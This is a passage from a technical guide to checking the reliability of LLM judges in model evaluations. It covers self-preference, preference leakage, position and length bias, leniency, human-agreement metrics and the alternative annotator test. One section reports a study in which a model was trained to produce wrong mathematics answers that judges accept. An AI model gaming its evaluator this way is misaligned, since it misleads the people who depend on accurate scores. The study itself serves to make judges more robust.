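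The pairs' equality depends on marks from two AI scorers, and those marks correlated only moderately (0.66). In a second experiment, with 90 texts written by models, Popov also found that the direction of the bias varies between judges. Under a neutral file name, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored their own families' texts 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its family's 0.28 points lower. The direction can also depend on whether the judge ranks or scores the answers. In the medical study, Claude Sonnet 5 ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, but gave them slightly lower scores. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge will favour answers from its own model family, and has to check it against other judges on the same answers.

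### Judges related through training data

A judge can be related to model B even if different companies made them, because developers often train models on answers written by other models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges related to the model that wrote the training data. The two can be the same model or members of the same family, or one can be built from the other or trained on its output. Preference leakage is the inflation of the trained model's scores caused by this relationship.

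The team had three "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3, each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller "student" models on each set of answers. The teachers then judged their students in pairs. A student's excess is its win rate under its own teacher minus its average win rate under the two teachers in the comparison, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, its average is 50% and its excess is 20%. The preference leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses.

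| Teachers compared | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores in the last row don't prove that GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 were neutral. The score compares the two judges with each other, so any bias they share cancels out. Both could have favoured the two students over a model trained on something else.

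Leakage grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher, and was greatest in the smallest students. It mainly affected subjective questions and criteria, so marking against a fixed reference answer is probably less vulnerable. Removing all 300 questions from B's training data doesn't help, because the remaining data can still teach B to write in a way the judge favors. Few developers disclose whose answers they trained on, but when a model's technical report names a teacher, the evaluator should treat that teacher's whole family as related to the model.

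### Choosing the judges

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different family than any of the models under test. Using a different model from the same family may not be enough. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. The gap was about the same for the judges' own answers alone, although the family figure includes each model's ranking of itself. When many models are being evaluated, every capable judge may be related to at least one of them.

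The usual alternative is a panel of judges from different model families. *CoEval* (2026) describes a system that uses such panels so that same-family preferences cancel out. They would cancel fully only if every model had a judge from its own family on the panel and every judge favoured its own family equally. In a balanced panel of four that averages its judges, Gemma's lift shrinks from 8.4 points to 2.1 and Llama's from 3.4 to 0.9, while a model from a fifth family gets no lift.

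The choice of panel can still change results. Awuni and colleagues found that panels with one judge from the same model family as a candidate disagreed with the balanced panel on 18.5% of comparisons. The balanced panel matched the human verdict on only 57% of the items where the graders agreed, compared with 42% for always giving the most common verdict. Mahbub and Feng recommend majority voting but report no test of it. The argument that panels reduce self-preference therefore rests mostly on arithmetic rather than test results.

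Changing the judge's prompt has mixed results. Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges choose between two answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), then took the majority. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason before voting reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it in several Qwen models.

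An evaluator who has to use a related judge can estimate how much this affects the comparison by adding an unrelated one. Suppose the judge that gave A 66% and B 72% belongs to B's family, and an unrelated judge gives them 61% and 63%. The unrelated judge scores both models lower, but the comparison depends on B's lead, which shrinks from six points to two. Self-preference is one possible reason for the four-point difference, but the unrelated judge could also be missing something that B does well. The 200 answers that people have marked can help show which judge is more accurate, if the evaluator compares the judges' errors separately for A and for B.

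## Testing the judge for position, length and leniency errors

A judge unrelated to either model can still prefer whichever answer comes first, reward padding or pass almost everything. An evaluator can test for these errors with few or no human labels by changing the judge's input in ways that have a known effect on the correct verdict. For example, the same answer should win after the two are swapped, and a correct answer should fail after a wrong number is put into it. Zheng and colleagues used swapping and padding in 2023 and found that most of the judges they tested favoured the first answer.

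It's best to run the tests on the evaluator's own questions with the final prompt, because small changes can affect the results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed which answer the judge usually preferred in 5 of 20 cases.

### Swapping the order of two answers

Position bias is a problem when the judge compares answers in pairs, and marking each answer on its own avoids it. To measure the bias, the evaluator shows the judge every pair twice, once in each order, in separate conversations. For example, if the judge compares A's and B's answers to the 300 questions this way and has to pick a winner each time, it gives 600 verdicts.

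| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| A wins both times | 110 |
| B wins both times | 130 |
| The answer shown first wins both times | 54 |
| The answer shown second wins both times | 6 |

The winner changes with the order on 60 of the 300 pairs, a flip rate of 20%. The answer shown first wins 348 of the 600 comparisons, or 58%. Position bias is usually measured as the distance from 50%, which here is 8 percentage points. A would have won 164 to 136 if it had always been shown first, but would have lost 184 to 116 if B had always been shown first. Using both orders and counting each flipped pair as half a win for each model gives B a win rate of 53.3%.

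If $f$ is the share of pairs where the first answer wins both times and $s$ is the share where the second does, then

$$\text{flip rate} = f + s, \qquad \text{position bias} = \frac{|f - s|}{2}$$

A judge can have a high flip rate and no overall position bias if it favours the first answer on some questions and the second on about as many others. Both figures are worth reporting because judging each pair in both orders removes the advantage of one position but doesn't show which answer is better when the verdict changes with the order.

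*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test that puts the same answer in both positions. The right verdict is a tie, so any preference must come from the position. Position probably has less effect when one answer is clearly better.

### Repeating the same judgment

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this but doesn't stop it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the share of verdicts that differed from the majority verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one small OpenAI judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for another when the temperature was set to 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs ten times each at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the pairs, and the same model won overall in every run.

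Repeating each comparison in the same order shows how much of the flip rate is random. If 5% of the verdicts in the example above changed on an identical rerun, about 15 of the 60 flips would probably have happened without the swap.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer. It will give identical verdicts on all 300 pairs in five runs, as long as the answers stay in the same order. But if the better answer comes first in half the pairs, the judge is right only half the time, which is no better than chance. A judge that passes every answer is just as consistent, and gives every model a score of 100%.

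Norman and colleagues ran both tests in a study of 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. Position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The table shows six of the judges. A repeatability of 1 means identical verdicts in every run, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Judge | Repeatability | Flip rate | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
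| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 0.083 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |

Of the judges tested for both repeatability and position bias, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable and the most biased. Individual runs matched its majority verdict 99.5% of the time, so the order of the answers must have caused nearly all the changes in its verdicts when the answers were swapped. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict almost as often after a swap, but it had little overall preference for either position, and its verdicts varied more between identical runs.

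The reported position biases are uncertain because they don't fit the flip rates. A bias of 0.192 should mean that the winner changes on at least 38% of pairs, twice the reported rate for Qwen 3 8B. The treatment of ties could explain the mismatch, or the reported figure may be the gap between the two positions' win rates instead of the distance from 50%. The flip rates alone show that this judge is repeatable but still depends heavily on the order of the answers.

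Norman and colleagues used one prompt for all the judges and turned reasoning off, or kept it to a minimum, where they could. Their results may therefore not apply to judges that reason before deciding, which is how many evaluators would use the same models. Flip rates also varied with the questions, and the median rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. A judge with a low flip rate on easy questions may therefore still have a high one on hard questions.

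### Damaging a good answer

The most useful test for single marking is to take answers that should pass, add an error to each, and check whether the judge detects it.

1. Collect about 60 correct answers, for example by writing out the reference answers in the style of the models under test.
2. Make a damaged copy of each with one serious error, such as a different final number, the wrong name, a reversed conclusion or a missing step that the question asked for.
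3. Have a person check that the original really is correct and that the damaged copy really is wrong.
4. Mix both versions in with ordinary answers and have the judge mark each in a fresh conversation.
5. Count how many originals the judge passes and how many damaged copies it fails, with a separate count for each type of error.

The first share estimates the judge's sensitivity, the share of truly correct answers it passes. The second estimates its specificity, the share of truly wrong answers it fails.

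*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) automated most of this for pairwise judging. The software cuts off the end of a good answer, shuffles its sentences, changes its numbers or removes names, then asks the judge to compare the result with the original in both orders. A small Qwen judge preferred the original in 81.5% of the English comparisons where it picked a winner, but gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of the pairs. The test needed no human labels, but it assumed that every change made the answer worse, which isn't always true. For example, the number-changing step leaves an answer with no numbers unchanged.

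Checking the damaged copies can take a lot of work. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool from the research organisation RAND that uses a language model to make these copies. For transcripts of AI agents, people had to edit 14 of the 16 damaged copies before using them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 15 of the 16 transcripts that met the criteria but only 11 of the 16 that violated them, a difference that would not show in a single accuracy figure.

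The undamaged answers need checking too. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a test that planted false claims and recorded which answers repeated them. The judge flagged some answers that had not repeated the planted claim, and these flags looked like false alarms. People reviewed 25 of these answers and found that 22 contained another real error, two had the wrong label, one was unclear and none was a definite false alarm.

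Small tests can miss common failures. Dev and colleagues used about ten samples for most tests, and a judge that catches ten errors out of ten could still be missing up to 26% of such errors. With 60 out of 60, the limit falls to about 5%. Planted errors are also probably easier to catch than real ones, so the test is better at exposing a bad judge than at showing that a judge is good. Changing only the final number makes it contradict the working above it, whereas a model that makes a mistake early on usually produces an answer consistent with that mistake.

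A cruder check is to pair each answer with the wrong question. Nearly all of these pairs should fail, so a judge that passes more than a few is too lenient to be useful.

### Padding an answer

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers beyond what their content deserves. Evidence is mixed on whether current judges still have it. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench pairs for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias is now much less of a practical concern, but warn against generalising beyond their prompt and measure.

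These correlations are surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs in both orders, two unrelated quantities would typically have a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 by chance, but most of the reported values are below 0.005. This could happen if the calculation recorded lengths by position but verdicts by answer. Swapping the order would then reverse the sign of the length difference without changing the recorded verdict, so the two orders would cancel out even for a judge that always chose the longer answer.

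A correctly calculated correlation could also miss length bias, because length and quality are related. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs, and the judge makes ten errors, all by choosing a longer, worse answer. The longer and shorter answers then win 50 times each, so length appears to have no effect on the verdicts, even though every error favours the longer answer. Conversely, a judge with no length bias will choose longer answers more often if they are better more often.

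Comparing an answer with a padded copy of itself avoids this problem. In KC's test, the padding repeats some of the answer's sentences. The judge preferred the padded copy in 3 of 40 comparisons in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). Each language had only ten original answers, so the difference between the languages is uncertain. Repeated sentences are also easy to spot, and a judge that ignores them may still prefer answers with extra detail that sounds relevant.

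Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested more natural kinds of padding. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts with pairs of answers that people have compared and adds one of 12 irrelevant features, such as greater length, fake citations or a more confident tone. A strong model then checks that the better answer is still better. The benchmark counts only pairs that the judge judged correctly before the change, so that a judge's lack of knowledge doesn't count as bias.

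With the 12 features combined, the study found consistent biases across its 18 judges, and some judges were much more susceptible than others. Part of the measured bias is probably random, because the test starts with correct verdicts and any chance change counts against the judge. It seems safest to assume that length can still affect the marks until a padding test on the judge being used shows otherwise.

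The evaluator could take 50 failed answers from each of models A and B, add a paragraph of true but irrelevant material to each answer, and have the judge mark them again. Rerunning the original answers shows how many marks change by chance. If 8 of the 100 padded answers now pass, compared with 3 of the unpadded ones, padding explains about 5 of the passes. This would be a concern if B's answers were much longer than A's. The evaluator should test layout the same way, because Dev and colleagues found that extra spaces and blank lines often disrupted judges' marking more than paraphrasing did.

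### Judges that pass too much

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that model judges were severely lenient on a task with no single right answer. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then used the same models to judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

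An overall accuracy figure would hide this leniency, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and caught 25% of invalid feedback would agree with people about 91% of the time, slightly less than the 92.5% for a judge that passed everything. It would also shrink a true gap of six points between two models to 1.3 points.

The study covers one difficult task, and the judges had no reference feedback to compare with. Other work also found judges to be lenient when marking answers right or wrong. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were wrong answers that they accepted. But the judge of legal questions described earlier was too strict, and *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on another benchmark. An evaluator therefore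 has to measure a judge's leniency on the task in question.

### Having the judge answer first

A judge without a reference answer can be lenient because it checks whether an answer looks plausible instead of working out whether it is right. Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a remedy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The judge, Qwen3 4B, had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was marking.

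The answers were unusually deceptive because Zhou had trained the model that wrote them to produce answers the judge would accept. The judge passed 94% of the trained model's answers, although only 20% were correct. On a subset of 128 problems, the judge still passed 71.9% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the solution. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, that fell to 1.2%, or roughly one wrong answer. A Llama judge passed 3.5% under the same procedure.

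The reason is simple if the judge really does answer independently. A wrong answer passes only when the judge makes the same mistake, so

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong answer}) \le 1 - a$$

where $a$ is the judge's own accuracy on those questions. Qwen3 4B solved about 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. The recompute prompt let through ten times as many wrong answers, so the judge's "own" solution must have depended on the answer in front of it.

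The judge's accuracy also limits how many correct answers it can pass. If it solves only 60% of the questions, it will fail about 40% of the correct answers. In Zhou's experiments on programming problems, answering first helped the larger judges but made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A model from the judge's family may also benefit if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

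Having the judge answer the question first is therefore most useful when there is no reference answer, the judge can solve nearly all the questions, and the answers are short enough to compare exactly. Bandyopadhyay (2026) gives some reason to expect these conditions, since models were better at answering questions than at judging their own answers on three of four reading benchmarks. But Zhou's result comes from easy problems and answers designed to fool the judge, so the gain will probably be smaller for most evaluators. Part of the gain may also come from a higher token limit. In a follow-up with Gemma, the judge that solved the problem first could use 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could use 256.

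*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten judges on answers with persuasive explanations. Having the judges answer the question first increased their rejection of wrong answers by only 13%, compared with 25% for an instruction to decide conservatively, and the effects differed between judges. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* shows that a judge relying on a mistaken belief can reject correct answers. The judge flagged 20% of correct answers as wrong when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question, apparently because the question led it to a different answer.

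For A and B, it would be better to have a strong model answer each of the 300 questions once, have people check those answers, and use them as references for both models.

### What repeated runs and panels can fix

Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how many runs this takes, using 29 pairs of similar quality and 50 runs on each. A single verdict matched the judge's majority over all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. A majority of three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and it took 11 to reach 95%. On the half of the questions where verdicts varied most, even 50 runs weren't enough for 95%. Each run put the answers in random order, so some of this variation was probably position bias, and it's hard to estimate how many runs would be needed to average out random noise alone.

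Most evaluators need an accurate total more than stable individual verdicts, and random changes largely cancel out in a total. Suppose the judge's marks on 30 of B's 300 answers are no better than coin flips. B's score would then typically vary by about 0.9 points between runs, and averaging ten runs would reduce that to 0.3. This improvement is small compared with the margin of error of about five points from having only 300 questions, so the money is usually better spent on more questions or more human marks.

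Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the verdict more stable, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge usually makes. If the judge passes a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, a majority of 11 runs will pass it 99% of the time.

Panels of different judges can do better than a single judge, but the gain may be small. In the study of programming feedback, a majority vote of 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues also tried rejecting any feedback that at least four judges called invalid. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and passed 95.5% of the valid feedback, but they needed human labels to find the best threshold. About 9.7% of the judges' labels were missing or unreadable. Repairing most of them cut the largest error in the majority vote's estimates of a model's share of valid feedback from 14.8 to 4.8 points. An evaluator should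 therefore count unreadable verdicts separately and rerun them.

Zhou tried an even stricter panel on the deceptive mathematics answers, using three judges from different model families and passing an answer only if all three accepted it. The panel still passed 55% of the wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected if the judges' errors had been independent. Training the model to satisfy all three judges made the problem worse, and a fourth judge not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers.

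## Comparing the judge with human graders

Planted errors and swapped answers can expose a bad judge, but to measure how often the judge is right, people must grade a random sample of the real answers. In the running example, this human-labelled sample has 200 answers, 100 from each model.

### Drawing and marking the sample

1. Tune the judge's prompt on other questions, and stop changing it before drawing the sample.
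2. Draw 100 of the 300 questions at random and take every model's answer to each one.
3. Give the graders the same question, reference answer and rubric that the judge saw. Hide the model's name and the judge's mark.
4. Have at least two people mark each answer without consulting each other, and save these first marks.
5. Have a third person, equally blind, settle the disagreements.
6. Compare the settled marks with the judge's, separately for each model.

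If people grade only the answers that look doubtful, the results give a poor estimate of the judge's overall accuracy. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) reports a check on both random and doubtful-looking comparisons. The judge matched the settled human marks on 92 of the 99 comparisons drawn at random (93%), but on only 14 of the 21 that the researchers added (67%). Pooling the two groups gives 88%, which doesn't estimate the judge's accuracy on either one.

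The sample also needs answers from every model being scored. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an otherwise careful check of its judge, using three randomly drawn items for each of 53 diseases or conditions. Three senior physicians who hadn't helped write the rubrics marked the answers without seeing each other's marks or the judge's. But all 159 answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the check can't show whether the judge is equally accurate on other models.

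Measuring the judge's agreement with people on the same examples used to tune its prompt would make the judge look better than it is. Suppose ten versions of a prompt each agree with people 85% of the time and make unrelated errors. On 100 labelled answers, the best of the ten would typically reach about 90% agreement by luck.

Graders who can see the judge's mark may adopt it. Zheng and colleagues showed experts GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench in cases where the two disagreed, and the experts were willing to change their choice in 34% of them. Some of those changes may have fixed mistakes, but a mark that a grader revises after seeing the judge's is no longer an independent check on the judge.

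Asking people whether they approve of the judge's marks is an even weaker check. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts found 96% of the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable, but the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' own was only 0.54, where 1 would mean the same ranking.

### The results for A and B

| Model | People's mark | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
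|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 62 | 6 | 68 |
| A | Wrong | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| B | Right | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| B | Wrong | 8 | 22 | 30 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers that the judge and the people mark the same way. Here it is 176 of 200, or 88%. Some of that would happen even if the judge marked at random. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

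where $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the chance agreement. People pass 69% of the 200 answers and so does the judge. If the two sets of marks were unrelated, both would pass 47.6% of the answers (0.69 × 0.69) and both would fail 9.6% (0.31 × 0.31), so chance agreement is 57.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572), or 0.72.

The same marks give the judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it fails. Youden's J is the sum of the two minus 1, so it is 0 for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 for a perfect judge.

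| Measure | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 86% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Sensitivity | 91.2% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Specificity | 87.5% | 73.3% | 80.6% |
| Youden's J | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The judge is easier on B than on A, passing 8 of B's 30 wrong answers but only 4 of A's 32. B leads by six points in the judge's marks but by only two in the human marks. The pooled figures don't show this difference, because the judge and the human graders each pass 138 of the 200 answers.

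The difference in specificity could still be due to chance. If the judge were equally strict with both models, a difference at least this large would appear in roughly one in six samples. Detecting a true difference of this size 80% of the time would take about 120 wrong answers from each model, which is more than A or B gives on all 300 questions. Evaluators with samples of ordinary size can rarely prove that a judge treats two models alike, so the tables for each model belong in the report even when the difference isn't significant.

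### What each measure hides

Raw agreement depends heavily on how many answers are right. In the study of programming feedback, a judge that passed everything would have agreed with people 92.5% of the time.

That judge gets a kappa of 0, but kappa also changes with the share of right answers. Suppose the judge keeps its pooled sensitivity and specificity, and the models improve until 95% of their answers are right. Raw agreement rises from 88% to 91%, while kappa falls from 0.72 to 0.43, even though the judge tells right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Kappas from tests of different difficulty are therefore hard to compare. Kappa also doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient.

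Sensitivity and specificity do show this, and they don't depend directly on the share of right answers. They can still change from one set of answers to another, because some wrong answers are harder to spot than others. When most answers are right, specificity is also less certain than sensitivity, because it is estimated from the wrong answers alone. B's specificity of 73.3% is based on 30 wrong answers, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 86%.

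Youden's J combines sensitivity and specificity into one number, so it doesn't show whether a judge's errors are lenient or strict. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity is more lenient than one with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but both have a J of 0.65.

Correlation, which many studies report for numerical scores, doesn't measure how harshly a judge marks. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares AI graders with teaching assistants on student projects marked out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the assistants (0.74), but its marks were 41 points lower on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's marks were only 6 points lower, but it had the weakest correlation (0.46). The AI graders used a slightly different rubric and didn't see a report of the code running, which may explain part of their lower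 marks. Opus's ranking of the students might still be useful, but its average mark would badly understate the quality of their work.

### One judge, three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues measured their 21 judges' agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench, on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, and on RewardBench, where each pair has a chosen and a rejected answer. The table gives kappa for eight of the judges, with their ranks among the 21 in brackets.

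| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 (13) | 0.633 (8) | 0.886 (2) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
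| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

Llama 3.3 70B changes rank the most, falling 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on all three benchmarks.

Some of the change in rank is noise. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges have kappas between 0.376 and 0.511, each with a margin of error of roughly 0.03. The judges in second to fifteenth place are all within that margin of Llama's score, so its fifth place there means little. Its fall on JudgeBench is real, though. It picked the correct answer only 66% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. MT-Bench hardly separates a judge like this from much better ones, perhaps because people's preferences between chat answers depend less on correctness.

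For questions with right answers, such as the 300 here, JudgeBench is probably the better guide to which judges to try. But a judge's JudgeBench score can't replace a human-labelled sample from the evaluation itself, because judges' rankings change so much between question sets.

### Ties and the gap between 85% and 0.48

Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, which they put at one third because there are three possible verdicts: the first answer wins, the second wins, or they tie. The arithmetic doesn't support this. With chance agreement of one third, 85% gives

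$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} = 0.775$$

A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%. That would happen only if one verdict made up more than four fifths of the marks, but Norman and colleagues describe the three verdicts as balanced.

A better explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. The paper defines the percentage to exclude comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. Zheng and colleagues' original MT-Bench results provide a check, because they report GPT-4's agreement with experts both with and without ties.

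| Comparisons counted | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| With ties | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |

The second row gives almost the same kappa that Norman and colleagues found. Of the 36 points between 85% and 0.49, 19 come from including the ties and 17 from correcting for chance. The match is this close partly by luck, because the judges differ and Zheng and colleagues also counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers.

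RewardBench supports the same explanation. Its human labels contain no ties, so chance agreement is about 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement should therefore give a kappa of 0.91, which is close to the reported 0.898.

Reporting kappa next to raw agreement is still good advice, as long as both are calculated on the same answers. Pass/fail marking avoids ties, but letting the judge or the graders answer "unclear" creates a similar problem. Leaving out the answers marked "unclear" removes the hardest cases and raises agreement, so the evaluator should state how many there were.

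### When the graders disagree

The judge can't agree with every human grader when the graders disagree with each other. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical benchmark, two physicians judged whether answers met each criterion in a rubric. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.512.

Evaluators often compare how much the judge agrees with people to how much people agree with each other. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and each grader misjudges 10% of the answers, independently of the others. Two graders will agree 82% of the time, because both are right on 81% of the answers and both are wrong on 1%. A perfect judge would agree with either grader 90% of the time, so a judge that agrees with a grader only 82% of the time is no more accurate than a single grader.

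Settled marks contain fewer mistakes than one person's first marks, so it is easier for the judge to agree with them. A fair comparison therefore uses each grader's first marks. In the random sample from *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, the judge agreed with one grader on 92.9% of comparisons and with the other on 90.6%, while the two graders agreed with each other on 92.7%. This is good evidence that the judge was about as reliable as either person on those items.

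Some disagreements aren't mistakes, because some items have more than one defensible rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such items in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most validations use forced choice, in which the grader picks one rating. The alternative is a response set, in which the grader ticks every reasonable rating. Someone who thinks an answer could fairly pass or fail ticks both. Under forced choice that person has to pick one, and people and judges may make that choice differently.

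This can make the worse judge look better. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are borderline and the graders, when forced to choose, fail all of them. One judge marks the 80 clear answers perfectly and passes the 20 borderline ones, so its agreement is 80%. Another makes ten mistakes on the clear answers but fails the borderline ones, and its agreement is 90%. The usual check favours the second judge, although the first never gave an indefensible mark. (If the graders were strict on purpose, the second judge's total would be closer to what they wanted, but then the rubric should say that borderline answers fail.)

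Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, the judge chosen using forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than the judge chosen using their method, which relies on response sets. The typical loss is presumably smaller. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, suggests adding a "maybe" option to yes/no ratings for cases where both answers are reasonable.

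For A and B, the graders could choose between pass, fail and "either is defensible". The evaluator can then report the judge's errors on clear answers separately. If many answers fall into the third group, the rubric probably needs to be more specific, and changing it means marking everything again.

### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures has a natural pass mark. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a judge could replace a human grader.

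1. Have at least three people mark 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
2. Set one person aside. On each item, compare how well the judge and that person match the remaining people.
3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$, which reflects the lower cost of using a judge.
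5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.1 for crowd workers. The choice can decide the result. Suppose the judge does at least as well as the first grader on 85 of 100 answers, and the grader does at least as well as the judge on 90, which puts the judge five points behind. With an allowance of 0.2, the test statistic is −3.0 and the judge wins. With an allowance of 0.1, it is −1.0 and the judge doesn't win. A pass against experts therefore means only that the judge isn't much worse than they are, not that it is as good.

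Six models took the test on ten datasets. With a simple prompt, none of them, including GPT-4o, passed on MT-Bench, although the older GPT-4 had agreed with MT-Bench's experts as often as they agreed with each other. A failure can mean that the data are too few or too noisy rather than that the judge is bad, because the test requires positive evidence that the judge is good enough. The MT-Bench data used in the test had only 120 items and three experts, who marked 82 items each on average. Disagreement among the experts also makes the test harder to pass.

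The method compares the judge with specific graders, so the same people have to mark every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human marks for each item, measures their agreement, then replaces one with the judge's mark and measures agreement again. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works with more than two graders. The test repeats this on many random redraws of the items, and the judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement by less than a tenth in at least 95% of them. For example, if the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel has to stay above 0.56.

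Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 47.3% with the best of up to five prompting methods. Part of that increase is probably luck, because they chose and tested the method on the same items. About 100 items were often enough for a judge to pass.

One of the datasets, a set of images, had true labels to check against. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, although labelling images is much more clear-cut than marking written answers.

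The test becomes meaningless when the human graders barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that guessed at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

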